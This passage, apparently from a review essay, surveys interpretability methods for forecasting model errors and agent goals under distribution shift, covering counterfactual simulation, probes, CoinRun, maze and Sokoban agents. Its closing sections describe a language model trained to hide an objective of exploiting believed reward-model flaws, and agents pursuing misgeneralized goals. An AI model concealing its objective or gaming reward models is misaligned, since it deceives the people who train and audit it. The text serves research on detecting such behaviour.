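The main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a place in the network that distributed alignment search has matched to the variable. It also needs a set of verified inputs, which are ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly. For each new prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and save its answer and the activations that stand for the variable.
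2. Run the model on a verified prompt, but overwrite the variable there with the saved value.
3. Work out what the model should now answer if its answer to the new prompt really came from that variable.
4. Repeat with other verified prompts.

score = (runs that give the expected answer) / (all runs)

Using several verified prompts averages out the effect of everything else in them.

Suppose the new prompt gives two example cities, both in Suriname, and then asks about Lima. The model answers "Suriname", perhaps copying the examples. If its country variable still holds Peru, inserting that variable into a prompt about Lagos makes the model answer "Peru". That answer doesn't match "Suriname", so the score is low and the method correctly predicts an error.

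The price task needs two insertions because it has two variables. Take an item at ₤12 with limits of ₤5 and ₤10, and suppose the model wrongly answers "yes". That answer requires both checks to be true, so the researchers test each one in a dollar prompt whose answer is "no" only because that check fails:

- An item at $9 with limits of $3 and $7 fails only the upper check. They insert the upper check from the lira prompt.
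- An item at $2 with limits of $6 and $11 fails only the lower check. They insert the lower check from the lira prompt.

If both answers change to "yes", the checks support the model's answer. If the model had correctly computed the upper check as false, the first answer would stay "no" and reveal the error. When the model answers "no" to a lira prompt, the researchers instead insert each check into a dollar prompt with the answer "yes" and see which check changes that answer.

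The method misses errors where the variable firmly holds the wrong value. For example, if the model wrongly computes the upper check as true, both answers change to "yes" and the wrong answer gets a high score. The method does detect answers that don't follow from the variable, and variables too weak to control other runs.

### Value probing and the rival methods

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on verified inputs to recognise the variable's value, such as whether a check is true or false. The score for a new input is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A low probability suggests the model doesn't clearly represent one value.

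Huang and colleagues expected this probability also to be low for activations unlike any in the verified set, but a linear classifier often makes it high. Suppose the activation x is usually near −1 for "false" and 1 for "true", and the classifier gives "true" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 0.5 the probability is 73%, but at x = 5, far from the classifier's training data, it is over 99.99%.

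They compared these methods with two other kinds of method. Output confidence is the average probability the model gave its own output, taken over either the first few tokens or the tokens that contain the answer. Correctness probes are classifiers trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using activations, either at the last token of the prompt or in parts of the network that play no causal role in the task. Unlike counterfactual simulation, these probes need examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model is usually right.

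### Results

The scores are AUC-ROC values, as for the "living room" classifier, and guessing gives 0.5. If a predictor gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.2, the right answer is higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

Here is one shift from each task:

| Change | Confidence, first tokens | Probe, last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
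|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Both example cities in one country | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Extra option that names a wrong answer as correct | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe on prices shows that testing on familiar inputs can mislead. With dollar signs, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. With lira signs, the probe was little better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation lost only about five points. However, that result depends on a hand-written rule for recognising "yes" and "no" in the model's reply. A version that instead uses the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.62 on lira prompts, no better than the other methods.

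Averaging the published figures over the five tasks and the ten shifts gives:

| Method | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variable | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Confidence, first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Correctness probe, last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Correctness probe, parts with no causal role | 0.73 | 0.68 |

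Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over prior baselines, which matches the gap in points between counterfactual simulation and the simplest confidence score. Its average lead over the best competing method on each shift is only about six points. That comparison is harsh because a developer wouldn't know in advance which competing method to choose. On longer Harry Potter passages, for example, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.93 and confidence in the first tokens scored 0.63, but when the researchers reworded the request, they scored 0.49 and 0.74.

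Confidence in the answer tokens therefore beat counterfactual simulation on the longer passages. Counterfactual simulation's only other loss was on exam questions whose options were labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta instead of A to D, where a probe at the last token of the prompt had the best score, 0.78. Some of its wins were narrow. On the reworded Harry Potter request, it scored 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the best confidence measure scored 0.74.

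Comparing the two probes gives cleaner evidence that causal variables matter. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so both probes read the same position and score almost the same. In the other three tasks, they read different positions. On familiar inputs, the two probes tied on the price and city tasks, but on all six shifts in these three tasks, the probe on the causal variable did better, by about 11 points on average.

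The advantage also grew with the size of the shift. Huang and colleagues repeated the cities task with both examples drawn from one of seven countries. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, confidence scored 0.90, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.69, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

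### What kind of forecast this is

Counterfactual simulation needs the new input and the model's answer to it, so it doesn't predict behaviour in advance. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes probes that evaluate a model's current run from forecasts of what it would do on other runs. Counterfactual simulation evaluates the current run, as an anomaly detector does, but it starts from a particular mechanism.

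A low score means that the known mechanism probably isn't producing the answer, but it doesn't identify what is. That is enough to predict the output when there are only two possible answers. In the cities task, which covers 158 countries, knowing that "Suriname" is wrong leaves 157 others. A developer would need to understand the copying to predict that the model would answer "Suriname". The model might also reach a right answer by another route, which the method would wrongly flag.

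One reason for this gap is that Huang and colleagues locate the variable using only inputs that the model gets right. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) suggests that this restriction is unnecessary. It reports that training the search to match the model's own output probabilities, instead of the correct answers, locates the variable better on inputs that the model gets wrong. Dropping the filter for right answers lowered interchange intervention accuracy on a multiple-choice task only from 90.2% to 89.3%. Nobody seems to have tested whether variables found in this way can predict which wrong answer a model will give.

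The high-level causal models were also already available, an advantage that a developer would often lack. The names and price tasks are so simple that a short program could check the answers, but nobody has an equally detailed causal model of how a neural network answers questions about international law. For the exam questions, the causal model describes only how the network chooses between options. If the network assigns high confidence to a false statement, its position variable will strongly indicate the wrong option.

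Huang and colleagues say that confidence scores have the advantage on tasks that rely on memorised knowledge. This fits the exam questions, where confidence scores reached 0.81 on familiar inputs and counterfactual simulation reached 0.79, but not the cities task, where counterfactual simulation was clearly better.

The researchers also chose the shifts, which they defined as changes that leave the right method of solving the task intact. They checked that the model still understood the task and discarded prompts with too many invalid answers. These conditions are sensible for a first test, but prompts from a new group of users wouldn't meet them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OOD-Prediction* contains 142,805 of the study's prompts, each labelled by whether the model answered correctly, so others can compare new methods on the same shifts. Shifts chosen by someone who hadn't seen the causal models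 would be a harder test.

### Judging computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, come closest to an independent replication. They asked two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then answer "yes" or "no" when asked if each program was correct. They tried to predict whether each answer was right, which they checked by running the programs.

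The causal model here has a single variable, the verdict, which determines the answer. It says nothing about how a model examines a program. Campos and colleagues fitted each method to programs in Python, C++ or Java and then tested it on the other two languages, with these average AUC-ROC scores:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
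|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correctness probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On Qwen, the results resemble those of Huang and colleagues. Three methods tied on the familiar language, and the two causal ones performed better on new languages. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal method.

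Performance dropped more when the kind of problem changed. Campos and colleagues trained the methods on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. On Qwen, every trained method fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. When the methods were trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly above the 0.67 for plain confidence. A new kind of problem is probably closer to the shifts that worry developers than a translation of the same problems into another language.

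Campos and colleagues also measured how well the methods ranked verdicts on different programs for the same problem. On new languages, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 on this measure for Qwen, so the causal methods' advantage there came mainly from identifying problems the model tends to misjudge.

One check on what makes a causal variable useful supports the causal approach. Value probing on random sets of directions in Qwen's activations, each the same size as the learned set, scored 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned set.

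Second, high interchange intervention accuracy does not guarantee that a variable predicts whether the output is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the variable produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of tests, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58. Layers where the swap worked in 54% to 64% of tests gave better predictions. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar in Llama, where some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors badly. They suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

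### Whether the features have to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a counterexample. It studied populations of models trained on two tasks, classifying strings of brackets and turning English statements into questions. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to unseen inputs, even where causal tests suggested that these patterns suppressed that behaviour.

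The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. An attention pattern may be a by-product of the kind of training that leads to the hierarchical rule, without causing it. In that case, the pattern distinguishes one model from another as long as its link with training holds. Huang and colleagues compare a single model's answers as its inputs change, and a by-product may well stop predicting correctness there.

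Reading features without first establishing what they cause does not seem to help predict behaviour on individual inputs either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. They had an AI agent (usually Claude Opus 4.8) read a conversation and estimate the probability that a particular edit would change an unexpected behaviour. They checked the estimates against repeated runs of the edited prompts. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

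None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether one caused the other, so the agent had to guess. In one successful case, a tool showed that a model was probably picking a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. Misleading tool output in other cases cancelled out these gains.

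This test is harder than Huang and colleagues' because the agent has to predict the result before seeing it, for behaviours that nobody had analysed. It also leaves out the step that may have made their method work, intervening on the model to find out what the variable does. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such experiments for checking causal claims, but add that it is often difficult to design one that isolates the suspected cause.

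## Predicting what trained agents pursue in new settings

Most of the forecasts so far concerned answers, such as a sum, a closing bracket or a choice between two names. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system often wants to know more broadly what it will try to achieve in an untested situation. If a network stores its goal as a variable, a researcher who found that variable could forecast many of the network's actions. Most of the evidence comes from small game-playing networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

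### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

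Nobody could have discovered this by watching the agent in training. Langosco and colleagues describe how to infer goals from behaviour with Bayes' rule. For two candidate goals G1 and G2 and an observed run τ, it gives

P(G1 | τ) / P(G2 | τ) = [P(τ | G1) / P(τ | G2)] × [P(G1) / P(G2)]

Let G1 be "get the coin" and G2 be "reach the end". In the training levels both goals lead to the same runs, so the first ratio on the right is 1. Watching even a million training levels therefore doesn't change an observer's odds between the two goals.

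Even the score on the new levels can overstate how much an agent pursues the coin. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

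Developers can largely fix the problem by varying the coin's position during training, without examining the network. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere. This fix only works if the developers already suspect that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level.

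"Reach the end" was ambiguous too, because the agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall. The agent had two outputs, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues had some internal evidence from the critic, whose estimate was highest near the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Anyone who took that estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

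The actor picks the agent's moves, so a goal decoded from the critic may not be what drives them. Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap for refusal, between what can be decoded from a network and what causes its behaviour. Here a new behavioural test revealed the right description, and the internal quantity would have led to the wrong forecast.

### Cheese in the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal in the part of a network that determines its moves. The network had 3.5 million parameters, and Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

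They first tried to predict which it would do. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese parts from the route to the corner. Three measurements of each maze went into a statistical fit:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

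On mazes left out of the fit, the fitted model predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, so the model removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. If the agent were only minimizing the time to reach the cheese, just the number of steps would affect its choice, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.

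This forecast was fitted to the agent's behaviour in thousands of mazes with the cheese outside the training region, so no one could have made it before the shift happened.

The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested them with activation patching in 200 mazes:

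| Source of the 11 channels' activations | Agent's most likely move at the decision square changed |
|---|---|
| Another maze, cheese in a different place | 40% |
| Another maze, cheese in the same place | 11% |

The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese. A further test in the appendix gives weaker support for this. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching in activations for cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, and patching in activations for cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. By that measure, most of the effect did not depend on where the cheese was.

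Editing the channels changed where the agent went. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value at a chosen spot, and the agent often headed for that spot and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to a target and calculated the geometric mean:

score = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even at 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating is only about 2.6%. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, so the agent's tendency to head for that corner was still affecting its path. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network has other ways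 of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether these activations encode how much the agent wants cheese. The researchers took the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first. In most cases, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the difference encoded the desire for cheese, it should work in both directions and in any maze, but it behaves more like a record of where the cheese is.

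The internal work therefore explained how the cheese's position reaches the agent's decision, and it gave the researchers partial control of the agent. Only the statistical fit predicted whether the agent would choose the cheese or the corner in a new maze. A direct test would have been to fit a second predictor to the 11 channels and compare it with the statistical fit on the same mazes, but nobody seems to have done this.

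### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Forecasting a network's actions from its internals is more likely to work if the network plans ahead, because the plan might be readable before the network carries it out. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent Sokoban network that runs its three layers three times before every move. Its designers didn't give it a model of the game to search with, but it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

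In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted which way a box would next leave the square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked.

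To check that the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to finish. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short way and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
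|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied greatly from probe to probe, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the difference is large in nearly every comparison.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on a network of the same design and on harder, standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction at one square changed what happened in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. The first figure is lower partly because the network resisted pushes that would have trapped a box. The probe for the agent's own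 movements was fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. Bush and colleagues got much better results on their simple levels, where they edited many squares and repeated the edits at every step.

The edits changed the network's route, but in most cases, when the researchers stopped editing, the network worked out a better plan and went back to pushing boxes onto targets as efficiently as it could. Someone who can read the plan can forecast the next 50 moves on a given board, but to forecast what the network will plan on a different board, they need to know how it builds and chooses plans.

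Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried to find that out from the weights. They found that individual channels represent the plan directly, so no probe is needed. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square is active if the network plans to push a box right from there. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Wiping what these had stored from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the plan channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

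The weights between these channels extend a plan one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

### Where the Sokoban explanation held and where it broke

The network had seen only 10 × 10 boards in training. Its output stage accepts no other size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with small probes that read the next move from the last layer. They then tried the network on a collection of puzzles made by people:

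| Board size | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The planning process still works on some much larger boards. Larger boards are also harder puzzles, so to test the effect of length alone, the researchers built long but simple zig-zag corridors. The network solved them up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much computation time it had.

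The 2025 work explained this failure. On a large board, the activations get weaker as the plan gets longer, and the plan fades before its two ends meet. As an invented example, suppose each extra square multiplies the activation by 0.8, so that only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Strengthening the weights by a factor of 1.2 raises the multiplier to 0.96, which leaves 54%. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows with every square. The experiments went much the same way. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25 and another puzzle up to 40 × 40, but stronger settings could make the activations chaotic. The paper is inconsistent about a factor of 1.4. Its main text reports that the network solved a 40 × 40 level at that setting, but its appendix shows a plan stuck in a loop.

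This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a wrong explanation would probably not have led to a working repair. But ordinary testing had found the failure a year earlier. Like Hooke's law, the explanation "the network extends plans until they meet" doesn't include the length at which it stops being true. The researchers learned that length by watching the activations on a board where the network failed.

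A different experiment came closer to forecasting a goal. The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so one would expect the network to prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the plan channels don't represent a route's length, and that the network tends to take short routes because their ends usually meet sooner. If so, the network should choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer route has a head start. They gave the network a starting state in which a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 both had two squares left to complete, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

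In ordinary play, "take the shortest route" and "take the first route that connects" nearly always agree, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided in training. Here the researchers derived the difference from the network's internals and then confirmed it, but only on one level and by writing the half-finished plans into the network's memory. They didn't show an ordinary board on which the two rules lead to different moves.

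They also list behaviour that their account doesn't cover. To save steps, the network sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, and they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change which plan the network follows, and they couldn't identify why. They examined one network closely and found similar structures in four others trained from different random seeds, but they caution that other designs or games may produce quite different algorithms.

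### A hidden objective in a language model

Unlike these agents, the language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2025 was trained to conceal its objective. They tested whether people could find that objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these supposed flaws, and it also began to exploit flaws it had only read about.

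Four teams who didn't know any of this then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to get around the model's training.

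The result shows that access matters, but not how much examining the internals helped. Every team that could examine activations could also search the training documents, which described the flaws outright. With only four teams, chance might also partly explain why the team with neither kind of access failed. A cleaner game would give one team the weights without the data and another the data without the weights.

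The way the objective generalised helps a forecaster, though. A description fitted to the model's behaviour might list the habits an observer had seen, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it would miss every reward-model flaw the model had not yet exploited. The description "does whatever it believes reward models favour" covers those flaws too, provided the forecaster also knows what the model believes.

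### One variable or many cues

The auditing game might suggest that a goal is a single thing inside a network, and that anyone who finds it can predict the network's behaviour in every setting. The edit to channel 55 also suggests this, since changing one number sent the agent somewhere else. If this is right, a causal abstraction with a variable called "goal" should hold in new settings, and researchers should be able to check it by swapping the variable's value between runs.

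On the other view, "goal" is a name for many cues that favour the same behaviour during training but different behaviours in new settings, much as a bag of heuristics can look like one algorithm on familiar sums. The game agents fit this view better. The maze agent responds to cheese through at least 11 channels and some unknown ones, and it is also drawn to a corner. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals that depend on the context.

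Langosco and colleagues give an even clearer example. They trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that show how many it holds. "Wants keys" is a fair summary of its behaviour in training, but an agent with a sensible concept of a key would not try to reach the display.

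These views lead to different forecasts when cues conflict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Finding an internal variable for "yellow" would not have been enough to predict that, because the network might also have had one for "line". The forecaster would need to know how strongly each one affects the choice. The maze study lacks the same information, because the researchers found where the network represents the cheese but not how it weighs the cheese against the corner.

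Training probably determines which view is right for a particular network. The language model in the auditing game was trained on documents that gave all its rewarded habits a common explanation, which gave it a basis for treating them as one thing. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training showed that the reward came from the coin rather than from reaching the end of the level. Commercial language models are trained on a lot of text about goals, including descriptions of how AI systems ought to behave, so their habits may be more unified than those of the game agents. But Marks and colleagues installed their objective deliberately, and an objective that a model picks up by accident may not have such a simple description for researchers to find.
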